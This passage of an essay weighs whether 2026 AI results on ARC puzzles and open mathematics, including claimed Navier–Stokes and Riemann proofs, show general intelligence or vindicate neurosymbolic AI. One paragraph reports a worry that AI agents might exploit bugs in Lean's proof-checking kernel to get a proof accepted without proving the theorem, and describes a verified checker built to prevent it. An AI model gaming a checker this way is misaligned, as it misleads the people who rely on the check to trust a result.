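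The systems that now do well don't share one new ingredient. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 87% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard and 76% on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. It used an open language model, compressed to fit on the contest's hardware. For the grid puzzles, several copies of the model independently wrote and tested programs, and another step revised their answers. For the games, each agent recorded which rules it had confirmed or ruled out. Some versions were also trained further on recordings of earlier attempts. Frieder concludes that the performance came from many complementary choices, "not from any single component".

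Chollet's argument holds up in one respect, which is that searching and checking clearly help. Poetiq's and Frieder's systems both generate candidate programs and test them against the examples, which is close to what he proposed in 2019. Astra did something similar without a code interpreter. In one game it invented a shorthand for its plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", and used it to keep track of moving parts. But the results contradict the idea that a neural network can't do much of this work itself, or that its designers have to supply the language of programs by hand.

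### Does success show general intelligence?

In 2019, Chollet suggested that people could teach a human-level ARC solver a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations. But he called this "highly speculative" and compared it to the 1970s hope that progress in chess would lead to progress in thinking generally. He was particularly worried that developers would find shortcuts.

One shortcut is to train a model on puzzles like those in the test. Chollet wanted a test that nobody could prepare for by generating unlimited practice material, but ARC turned out not to be one. *MADIL* (2025) describes how the MindsAI team created a very large number of artificial ARC-like puzzles and trained a language model on them. With millions of practice puzzles, some may be so similar to a hidden one that the model only has to retrieve the answer. OpenAI's critics pointed out that o3, too, had trained on the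 public ARC puzzles. A model can still become a specialist in puzzles of this kind even if the test puzzles are kept private so that it can't memorise their answers.

A system can also score higher by using more computing power rather than more intelligence. *ARC Prize 2024* estimated that one method could reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1 if a language model wrote and corrected about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. Such a score would reflect the budget more than the model's insight. This objection applied to o3's most expensive run, where 172 times as much computing added only 12 percentage points, but not to the contest winners of 2026, who had about three minutes per puzzle on four graphics cards.

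Training for the test is harder to rule out, though it explains less of the success on ARC-AGI-3. A player can't recall the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to discover them through its own moves. Astra did this in fewer moves than most people. This is strong evidence that it can quickly learn small, unfamiliar systems of rules, which is much of what ARC was meant to measure. However, the test counts only the experience a player gains during the game, not the training before it.

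Success at these games does not by itself establish general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied to one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude at that class. Chollet admitted in 2019 that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict performance on anything else, and the first evidence from GPT-6 Astra suggests they may not. Astra's standard score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7%, up from 7.8% for the model it replaced, but TNW reports that both models scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a broad set of tests from the company Artificial Analysis.

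If ARC-AGI-3 measured general intelligence, such a huge gain should have shown up more widely. Astra did improve at some long professional tasks, though, and one comparison can't settle how well ARC predicts other abilities. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result "great and impressive" but not proof of general intelligence, and expected the model to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. Mike Knoop, the other co-founder of ARC Prize, similarly said that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

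## Are today's best systems already partly symbolic?

The best entries on the ARC puzzles pair a neural network with code that a computer runs and checks. Marcus calls such combinations neurosymbolic and counts their success as a success for symbolic AI. His opponents answer that a neural network with a calculator is still a neural network. Much of the disagreement is about whether a system counts as symbolic when the symbols are outside the network.

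### Four places where symbols can enter

Suppose a developer wants a language model to multiply 47323 by 19223 correctly. Symbolic programs can help in four places:

| Place | How it would help with the multiplication | In the leading systems of 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A program generates millions of correct sums for the network to learn from | Probably, though companies disclose little |
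| Tools | The network writes a line of Python, and a computer runs it | Yes |
| Harness | Software asks several times and keeps the commonest answer | Yes |
| The network's design | Engineers wire a multiplication unit into the network | No |

A network trained on symbolic data has to multiply by itself, because the program that generated its exercises isn't available when it answers. With a tool, the network only has to recognise that the question calls for multiplication and write `47323 * 19223`. The harness can detect a mistake but doesn't do the multiplication.

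The transformers behind most leading language models have no built-in rules of arithmetic or logic, so any such rules they contain came from training.

Whether today's best systems are partly symbolic therefore depends on whether we count their tools and harnesses or only the network's design. Chollet counts the tools. In a post quoted in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025), he describes a code interpreter as "a symbolic system of enormous complexity", which in his view makes joining one to a language model obviously neurosymbolic. He puts AlphaGo, the Go program that combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, in the same category. Belle and Marcus likewise call neurosymbolic AI a "broad church". This broad use of the word is legitimate, but it tells us little about how a system reasons.

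### Marcus's claim of vindication

Marcus's case is partly about who was right in an old quarrel. In 2018 he described deep learning as "simply one tool among many" and called for systems that combine it with symbols. That year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a G7 audience that making such hybrids was as foolish as adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. He said recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside".

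In 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a code interpreter, which lets the model write Python programs and have a computer run them. Marcus points out that this puts a program inside the system. He illustrates the benefit with a crossword. ChatGPT, apparently without the interpreter, stacked START, TRACE, ACORN, REACT and TENTS in a five-by-five grid. It reported that the fourth word down was REACT, but the fourth column spells RCRCT. When o3 used code, it built a grid in which every row and column was a word. Marcus also suspects that most companies now train their models on the output of symbolic rules, and names DeepSeek as one that has acknowledged doing so.

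In April 2026 Marcus found what he considered even better evidence in the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he describes a 3,167-line "kernel" called print.ts, with 486 branch points (places where a program does one thing or another depending on a condition) and 12 levels of nesting. He argues that Anthropic used classical symbolic AI there because a language model alone is too erratic. In a post on X, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code. In a World Science Festival interview, *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, he said of the harness in general that it "is really symbolic AI".

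### Is a harness symbolic AI?

Stripped of its details, the central loop of a coding agent looks like this:

```
repeat:
    reply = model(conversation)
    if reply asks for a tool:
        check that the user allows it
        run the tool
        add the result to the conversation
    otherwise:
        show the reply and stop
```

This is literally a symbolic program, since it consists of explicit instructions about variables. But it contains nothing specific to the bug the user wants to fix. The model reads the code, guesses the cause, decides which tool to use and writes the repair.

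Classical symbolic AI meant something more specific than software. A theorem prover or an expert system represents the facts of a problem as symbols and derives new facts from them. In an earlier article quoted in his 2025 essay, Marcus lists web browsers, email programs and word processors among the things that use symbolic techniques. He is right, but nobody thinks a word processor reasons. The number of branches in a file measures how complicated the software is. A branch might check whether the user has pressed "cancel" or whether a file exists.

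A better way to find out how much the harness contributes is to make it very small. A 2025 version of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, has a core of about 100 lines of Python. With a strong model, it solved about 65% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software bugs. So an agent can be useful without half a million lines of symbolic code, though it does need some tools, since even this small version could run commands and test its repairs.

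A good harness can still make a large difference to a model's score, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. But that harness mainly preserved the model's own reasoning and did no reasoning itself.

### Who wrote the program?

Another rebuttal is that when o3 solves a problem with Python, the interpreter executes the program exactly, but a neural network wrote it. The network had to choose the variables, order the steps and state the rule in a form that works for any input, which critics said networks couldn't do.

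In *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, a Hacker News discussion of Marcus's essay, one commenter called the argument "a surrender" because, on this definition, the AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. That is unfair to Marcus, who was asking for hybrids long before then. But his older argument was also that a mind must contain certain machinery, including operations over variables and structured representations. Giving a network an interpreter doesn't show that the network needed such machinery built in.

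Marcus replies that a model still writes code by similarity to its training examples, so its programs are often wrong when a problem is unfamiliar. That was a reasonable criticism of the models of 2025, but it is hard to reconcile with the new mathematics of 2026.

Models can also manipulate symbols without an interpreter. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* describes a competition problem in which the parabola y = x² − 4 turns 60° anticlockwise around the origin, and the solver has to find where the old and new curves meet in the lower right quadrant. The models apply the rotation formula and get

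x² + 2√3xy + 3y² + 2√3x − 2y − 16 = 0

They then work laboriously through the remaining algebra in their chains of thought. A neater solution uses the parabola's symmetry to show that the point must lie on the line y = −√3x, which leaves only x² + √3x − 4 = 0 to solve. Epoch AI found that language models had so far tended to do long calculations rather than look for such insights. That is a fair criticism of their style, but working through algebra is symbol manipulation.

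### The bitter lesson

The principle most often cited against Marcus comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but general methods that could use ever more computing power then overtook those programs. The lesson is bitter because the knowledge researchers had worked so hard to build in ended up holding their programs back.

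Sutton still holds this view, and told Nature that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". In the same article, LeCun calls neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. One difficulty is that backpropagation works by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would affect the result, whereas a symbolic rule either applies or doesn't. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem when models use tools such as Python, because developers can reward a model for a right answer without tracing the error back through the tool.

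The bitter lesson counts against symbolic methods less than people often assume. Sutton named two methods that keep improving with more computing power, learning and search, and search was central to symbolic AI. He objected to building in human knowledge by hand. A Python interpreter avoids that objection because it contains no knowledge about any particular problem. Mathlib, the human-written library of formal mathematics for the proof checker Lean, is closer to what he warned against. Marcus puts it at over two million lines, written by hundreds if not thousands of people.

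Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a different reason to expect symbols to matter less inside machines. Sun argues that people use symbols because they can't handle the full complexity of the world. A traffic light reduces a busy junction to three colours so that a driver can decide instantly. Self-driving cars that could each track every other vehicle wouldn't need the light. As models become richer, the need for explicit symbolic reasoning should therefore fall.

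This fits driving better than mathematics. A statement about all prime numbers is not a simplified picture of something richer, and proving it still takes many exact steps. Sun's other claim, that people will keep needing symbols to check what machines have done ("Symbols are not intelligence. Symbols are interfaces."), applies to mathematics very well.

### From formal proofs to plain English

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, is a natural comparison because AI systems used very different methods to earn a medal there in consecutive years.

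AlphaGeometry, from Google DeepMind, is neurosymbolic by almost any definition. A symbolic engine works out everything that follows from the facts of a diagram. If that doesn't prove the theorem, a neural network suggests a new point or line, and the engine tries again. The network learned from 100 million examples generated by a symbolic program. The engine alone solved 14 of 30 past Olympiad problems, and adding the network raised this to 25, according to a 2024 paper in Nature.

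AlphaProof uses a neural network to propose proof steps in Lean, a formal proof language. Lean rejects the invalid steps, and the network trains on the proofs that succeed. In July 2024, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring one point below the gold-medal threshold. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) presented the two systems as a model for the whole field.

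A year later, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems, writing their proofs in ordinary English.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 (silver) | 35 (gold) |
| Language of the proofs | Formal languages | English |
| Preparation | People translated the problems by hand | None, the models read the original text |
| Time | Up to three days for one problem | The contestants' two sessions of 4.5 hours |
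| What checked the steps | Symbolic programs, during the search | People, afterwards |

The problems differ from year to year, and neither company has fully disclosed its model's training data, which may have included formally checked proofs. But these results show that a network can write rigorous proofs of this difficulty without using a symbolic system while it reasons, since OpenAI's model had no tools.

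### The mathematics of 2026

Olympiad problems have known solutions, and strong students can solve them in hours. In 2026, AI systems began to solve problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

In September, OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in a finite time. Whether this could happen had been an open question for about 90 years. Conover (2026) reports in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that OpenAI used thousands of agents.

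The timing suggests that Lean did not find this argument. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the agents reached their solution after about 88 hours, and that GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean. The translation may not have been faithful. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A proof checker guarantees only the formal proof, so if an AI has found a different route while translating, the check may provide no evidence about the original argument.

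On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the internal model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation (such as y² = x³ − 2), whether it has a solution in whole numbers. One of the new papers proves the same for fractions.

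Almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average computing used was equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The model worked on these problems without months of guidance from someone like Alpöge and without a swarm of agents.

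It is less clear how much symbolic help the model had. OpenAI's announcement doesn't identify the tools it used, and Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Two facts limit what the tools could have done:

- On October 10, only 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. By November the share with checkable code was about 45%, according to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. For the rest, a finished Lean proof can't be what told the model that its argument worked, unless OpenAI kept that proof back.
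- Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. A program can sometimes find a counterexample by trying millions of cases, but it can't establish a statement about infinitely many cases that way.

Mistakes also got through without Lean. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days, and 14 others needed repairs, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics.

### Who did what in the Riemann proof

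The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that, under the hypothesis, all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. This gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. One of OpenAI's October papers had proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Six weeks later, Alpöge and Claude claimed a proof that all the non-trivial zeros lie on the line.

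In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length a statement in which Alpöge described the collaboration. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the hypothesis in a different setting, called function fields. The proof depends on multiplicity, which roughly means making a function equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent.

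Alpöge chose the direction. He saw how to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified "toy" problem, and steered the work to a real situation that resembled it. There, each link in a chain of operations called theta lifts could stand in for one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested using √X links for a sum over primes up to X, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand links. Alpöge says this was one of tens of such moments, and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

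Lean's certain contribution was to establish that the proof is right. Written out in ordinary language, the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released it only as code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that people had to confirm:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained one that experts had examined.
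2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not an easier one with the same name. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

Neural networks also helped with the checking. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, used Claude Code to run their tests. But the symbolic checkers produced the results, and anyone can repeat the checks.

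Proof checkers can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, including bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is accepted. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner hasn't seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to, but he still built con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. He finished it just in time for the Riemann proof.

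A proof of this length needs such a program because small errors add up, as they do in Tower of Hanoi. A model that got only one line in a million wrong would still make about 17 mistakes in 17 million lines. A proof checker finds these mistakes, and the model can then repair them.

### Marcus's reading of the proof

Marcus argues that the Riemann proof was a joint victory for a brilliant mathematician, a language model and symbolic AI. He points out that Alpöge guided the work for months and that it relied heavily on Lean and Mathlib. Most other fields have no equivalent tools, because computers can't verify something like a business plan the way they can verify a proof. He compares the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov, an "amazing use of brute force in a special-purpose way" that led to little else.

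He is right about Alpöge's importance and that exact checking is hard to get outside mathematics and software. However, calling Lean a symbolic AI "solving system" gives it too much credit for the ideas. Lean has routines that fill in small steps automatically, but it could not have suggested a chain of √X theta lifts, and its role was closer to checking the proof very strictly.

The comparison with Deep Blue is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general language model that people use for many kinds of work. Marcus also had not heard of any new techniques in the proof, but Alpöge's account describes new ideas from Fourier analysis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that explains the proof's "new ideas".

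People still don't understand the proof well. With help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements and relies on the Lean code for what it leaves unproved. A shorter Lean version, with 76,000 lines, appeared five days after the original.

### The same model with and without tools

Marcus's favourite comparison of the same model with and without tools comes from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025. The test was Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 experts. Scientific American reports that Grok 4 scored 25.4% on its own and 38.6% with tools. A version that used several agents at once reached 44.4%.

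The tools that produced the 13-point gain included web search as well as code, so part of the gain may have come from looking up facts, such as details of hummingbird anatomy, rather than from symbolic reasoning. OpenAI's April 2025 release of o3 offers a cleaner comparison. On that year's AIME competition, o3 scored 88.9% without tools and 98.4% with Python. Python helped, but the network could solve most of the problems without it.

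The gain also depends on the model. A classical planner tripled GPT-5.4's score on the disguised block puzzles, but Gemini 3 Flash solved nearly all of them without one, so a planner could have added little.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published such a test for research mathematics. A useful one would keep the weights, problems and computing budget the same while adding Python, then Lean, then Mathlib, then web search. The model would also need some training without tools, since one that always had Python in training may do badly without it.

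Even if the model solved far fewer problems without tools, that wouldn't show that the network can't reason with symbols. With a long enough chain of thought, a transformer can in theory carry out any program that Python can run. But it writes perhaps a hundred tokens a second and sometimes makes mistakes, while an ordinary processor performs billions of operations a second almost without error. For calculations that a model could write out step by step, a tool mainly adds speed and accuracy.

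Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a study by Duggan, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz in which a neurosymbolic planner used close to a hundredth of the energy of the neural system it was compared with. Marcus acknowledges that the planner was built for a single purpose, and he would prefer a general system that works out for itself what kind of symbolic machinery a problem needs. A language model that writes a Python program for each new problem already does some of this.

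## Can a system solve hard problems and still not be intelligent?

Someone could accept every AI result of 2026 and still deny that the systems behind them are intelligent. People who take this position usually argue that intelligence depends on how a system reaches its answers, so a right answer reached in the wrong way doesn't count. Teachers apply the same reasoning to a pupil who copies a perfect exam paper from a neighbour.

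The philosopher Ned Block called this view psychologism in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He claimed that two systems could behave identically, whatever anyone asked them, and yet only one of them be intelligent, because they process information differently.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's example is a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to work out whether it is a person. Before the test, programmers write down every possible conversation, up to a certain length, in which the partner's side makes sense. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The machine might seem witty and well-read, but it only retrieves text. Block concluded that the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers.

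Nobody could build this machine. Suppose the judge can choose from 50,000 tokens and types 100 of them in all, which is about 75 words. The number of different things the judge could type is

50,000^100 = 5^100 × 10^400 ≈ 10^470

and the machine needs an entry for each. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Most of those inputs are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would be 10^100 inputs. A language model with a trillion weights stores 10^12 numbers, so it can't hold a separate reply for every conversation. It has to work out most of its replies in some other way.

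The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thinks the size of Block's machine doesn't matter. He argues that once we accept that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, it is an open question how big such a system must be, and that language models show it can be much smaller than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what is in dispute. We are sure that Block's machine is unintelligent because we know it only looks things up. The experiments inside language models found more than lookup, such as the intermediate step from Dallas to Texas.

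Block's machine is a good argument against defining intelligence purely by behaviour, at least for anyone who agrees that the machine isn't intelligent. It doesn't show that any real system lacks intelligence. If Block is right that internal processing matters, evidence about that processing can also count in a system's favour.

Block also stipulates that the two systems would behave identically in every possible situation, so no test could tell them apart. Real systems that get the same answers in different ways usually behave differently in some situations. A network that recognises dogs by their tags will fail on a dog without one. How a real system reaches its answers therefore has practical consequences, and researchers can investigate it.

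### Why symbols would not satisfy Searle

Bui's argument about understanding relies on the Chinese Room, which Searle introduced in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) to criticise symbolic AI. His main examples were programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man orders a hamburger, gets one that is burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't mention whether he did. The program relied on an explicit description of what normally happens in restaurants.

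In the Chinese Room, Searle imagines himself following a rulebook by hand, as these programs did by machine, and still understanding no Chinese. Critics who want to add symbols to neural networks can't use this argument, because a logic engine or a Python interpreter would give the person in the room more rules to follow without helping him understand Chinese.

Searle's argument also applies to neural networks. One reply to him was that the program might simulate every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered that a man could carry out the same simulation by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines, but held that running a program is never enough to produce thought.

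The best-known reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and the system as a whole might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle responded that if he memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

That response depends on our picturing the scene correctly, which is harder than it seems. A model with 70 billion weights performs about 140 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token, and a person doing one every second would need more than 4,000 years. Intuitions about a man with a book are a weak guide to a process on that scale, so we have reason to trust that response less, though this doesn't refute Searle. No experiment could settle the question, because the room's answers are perfect by assumption in Searle's story.

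### Would causal reasoning help?

Some critics think the missing ingredient is an understanding of cause and effect. Judea Pearl has described the achievements of deep learning as "just curve fitting" and wants machines that can infer causes from what they observe. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis have called for systems with a built-in grasp of time, space and causality.

Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, rejects both proposals, arguing that computation can't understand anything. Bishop calls believing otherwise a category mistake, a term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's example, a visitor who has seen all the colleges and libraries asks where the university is, as though it were one more building.

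Bishop draws on the Chinese Room and two other arguments. One, the Penrose–Lucas argument, is based on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Human mathematicians can supposedly see those truths, so, according to the argument, they are not running a program. The other, which Bishop calls "dancing with pixies", is that almost any physical object could count as running almost any program under a suitable interpretation. If running the right program were enough for conscious experience, experience would be everywhere, even in a rock. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that no program produces experience.

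If Bishop is right, adding symbols, causal reasoning or better circuits would fail for the same reason. His three arguments are all contested. Gödel's theorem, for instance, applies only to consistent systems, and nobody has shown that human mathematicians are consistent. The argument about rocks concerns conscious experience, which a system might not need in order to reason.

Bishop also makes testable claims, and the evidence has gone against them. Neural networks represent things as points in a numerical space, and Bishop doubted that this suits a world in which "banana" and "door" have no natural order. Language models represent words this way and handle them well. Bishop also wrote that there had been almost no progress in getting machines to apply knowledge from one domain to another. A single model can now write software, translate and prove theorems, which is hard to reconcile with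 that description.

### What a right answer is evidence of

A different objection concerns the logic of testing. According to Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, people who infer general intelligence from test scores reason like this:

1. A system with general intelligence would pass the test.
2. This system passed the test.
3. So this system has general intelligence.

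Passing a test doesn't prove that a system is intelligent, because it may have passed for some other reason. Inferring intelligence from the result is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Roitblat points out that we can't tell from missing cookies who took them, or from a good exam result whether the student knew the subject or only the answer key.

Roitblat imagines developers generating every pattern of coloured cells that would make sense in an ARC puzzle, paying people to label each pattern with its rule, and training a model to repeat the labels. The model would score well, although people had done all the reasoning. Roitblat calls this plausible, but a full ARC grid has 900 cells in ten colours, so there are 10^900 possible grids. Developers would have to rule out nearly all of them as senseless before anyone could label the rest. Teams have done a milder version of this by training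 models on large numbers of artificial puzzles.

Roitblat is right about the logic, but the same objection applies to nearly everything people learn from experience. A doctor who infers measles from a rash also affirms the consequent. The inference can still be a good one, because a rash makes measles more likely without proving it. Evidence of this kind follows Bayes' rule:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the result if the idea is true ÷ chance if it is false)

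Suppose we begin by giving a 10% chance to the idea that a system can reason about new problems, and 90% to the idea that it relies on memorised answers. With invented but reasonable figures, the results might change our minds like this:

| What the system does | Chance if it reasons | Chance if it memorises | Probability afterwards that it reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a test whose answers are online | 90% | 60% | 14% |
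| Passes a test with unpublished questions | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Solves a problem that nobody had solved | 20% | 0.2% | 92% |

By the same calculation, the mathematical results of 2026 are very strong evidence against memorisation but weaker evidence of general intelligence, because a system that was good only at mathematics would produce them too. Evidence of generality has to come from many different kinds of task. Roitblat also writes that claims of machine cognition are extraordinary and need extraordinary evidence, which treats the question as one of probability rather than strict logic.

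Roitblat's other main argument is that people do most of the work behind a model's success. He lists 17 human contributions, from the training data to the prompt, and one by the machine, adjusting its parameters. He compares this to a runner who drives most of a marathon course and walks the last few feet. But the number of contributions is a poor measure of how much work each side did. Nobody designed the method of adding on a circle that Nanda and colleagues found in their network; it came from adjusting the parameters.

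Roitblat doubts in particular that models can have insights. His example is whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, which leaves 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time. The insight is that each domino covers one black and one red square, but the missing corners are the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Roitblat argued that models could repeat insights found online but could not solve an insight problem with no known answer. OpenAI's October papers included full solutions to more than 200 open problems, and it is hard to believe that none needed such an insight.

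### The case that AI already has human-level intelligence

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in Nature that current language models already have general intelligence. They started from a common definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to an article by Erika Johnson for the University of California, they do not think general intelligence requires perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like way of thinking, or superhuman abilities.

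They sort the evidence into three tiers:

| Tier | What it takes | Do models meet it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent practical and creative reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not required, since few people meet it |

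For the lowest tier, Johnson cites an experiment in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people.

The comment's central argument is that it is only fair to judge machines' intelligence as we judge other people's, by what they say and do. Chen and colleagues observe, in a passage quoted by Daily Nous, that with other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads". They answer the objection that models lack bodies by noting that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech. They also reject the objection that models don't set their own goals, arguing that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question.

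### What the critics replied

The philosopher Edward Feser objected that the comment's definition begs the question. If intelligence is just the ability to do certain tasks, a machine that does them is intelligent by definition, and the view that the process matters is ruled out without argument. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, whatever it is made of. But an argument from behaviour alone is closer to behaviourism, because functionalists can also consider what happens between input and output, and they needn't call Block's machine intelligent.

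In response to the point about fairness, Maudlin argues that we know more about people than what they say, including that they have human brains and aren't secretly looking up the answers. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that the shop also sells convincing fakes. By Bayes' rule, the same behaviour can justify different conclusions about people and machines because we start with a higher probability that people are intelligent. This justifies asking for more evidence from machines, but not ignoring that evidence however much there is.

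Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of their behaviour, whereas we can explain language models' behaviour by the training that optimised them to predict tokens. *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, adds that a system can be too complex to trace step by step and still be explainable in principle.

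This reply confuses how a network was trained with what it learned. Training rewarded the network for predicting the next token, but we can't infer from that which method it uses, just as natural selection explains why people have brains but not how they do long division. Vannacci would accept general intelligence only if a system's behaviour went beyond what its known mechanism can explain. If neuroscientists completely explained the human brain, people would fail that test too.

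In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus offer evidence that similar answers can come from different processes. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from those without. The birds succeeded with new photographs too, but nobody concluded that they could reason abstractly. More recently, researchers asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings of the two groups often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even if the material explicitly flagged the uncertainty.

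This reply is stronger than Vannacci's because the difference it identifies matters in practice. A model that is confident on poor evidence will mislead the people who rely on it. But the study shows a fault in the models' judgement, not an absence of intelligence, and better training might correct it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that models lack persistent goals and are unreliable outside curated tests. Researchers can check both claims for each new generation of models.

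Part of the disagreement is over what "artificial general intelligence" means. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, but some people have since weakened it to mean good test scores or economically useful work. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, also writes that the meaning has slipped since the term was used only in technical papers. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises Chen and colleagues for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they meant the same thing, and finds the question more troubling than their answer.

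### Testing an unfamiliar kind of mind

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who likened the arrival of chatbots to the sudden appearance of a space alien that could talk to us. Sejnowski asked what kind of intelligence chatbots have if it isn't human. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that researchers could find out by adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who can't explain how they think either. Marcus's experiment with infants, for example, measured how long they looked towards a speaker.

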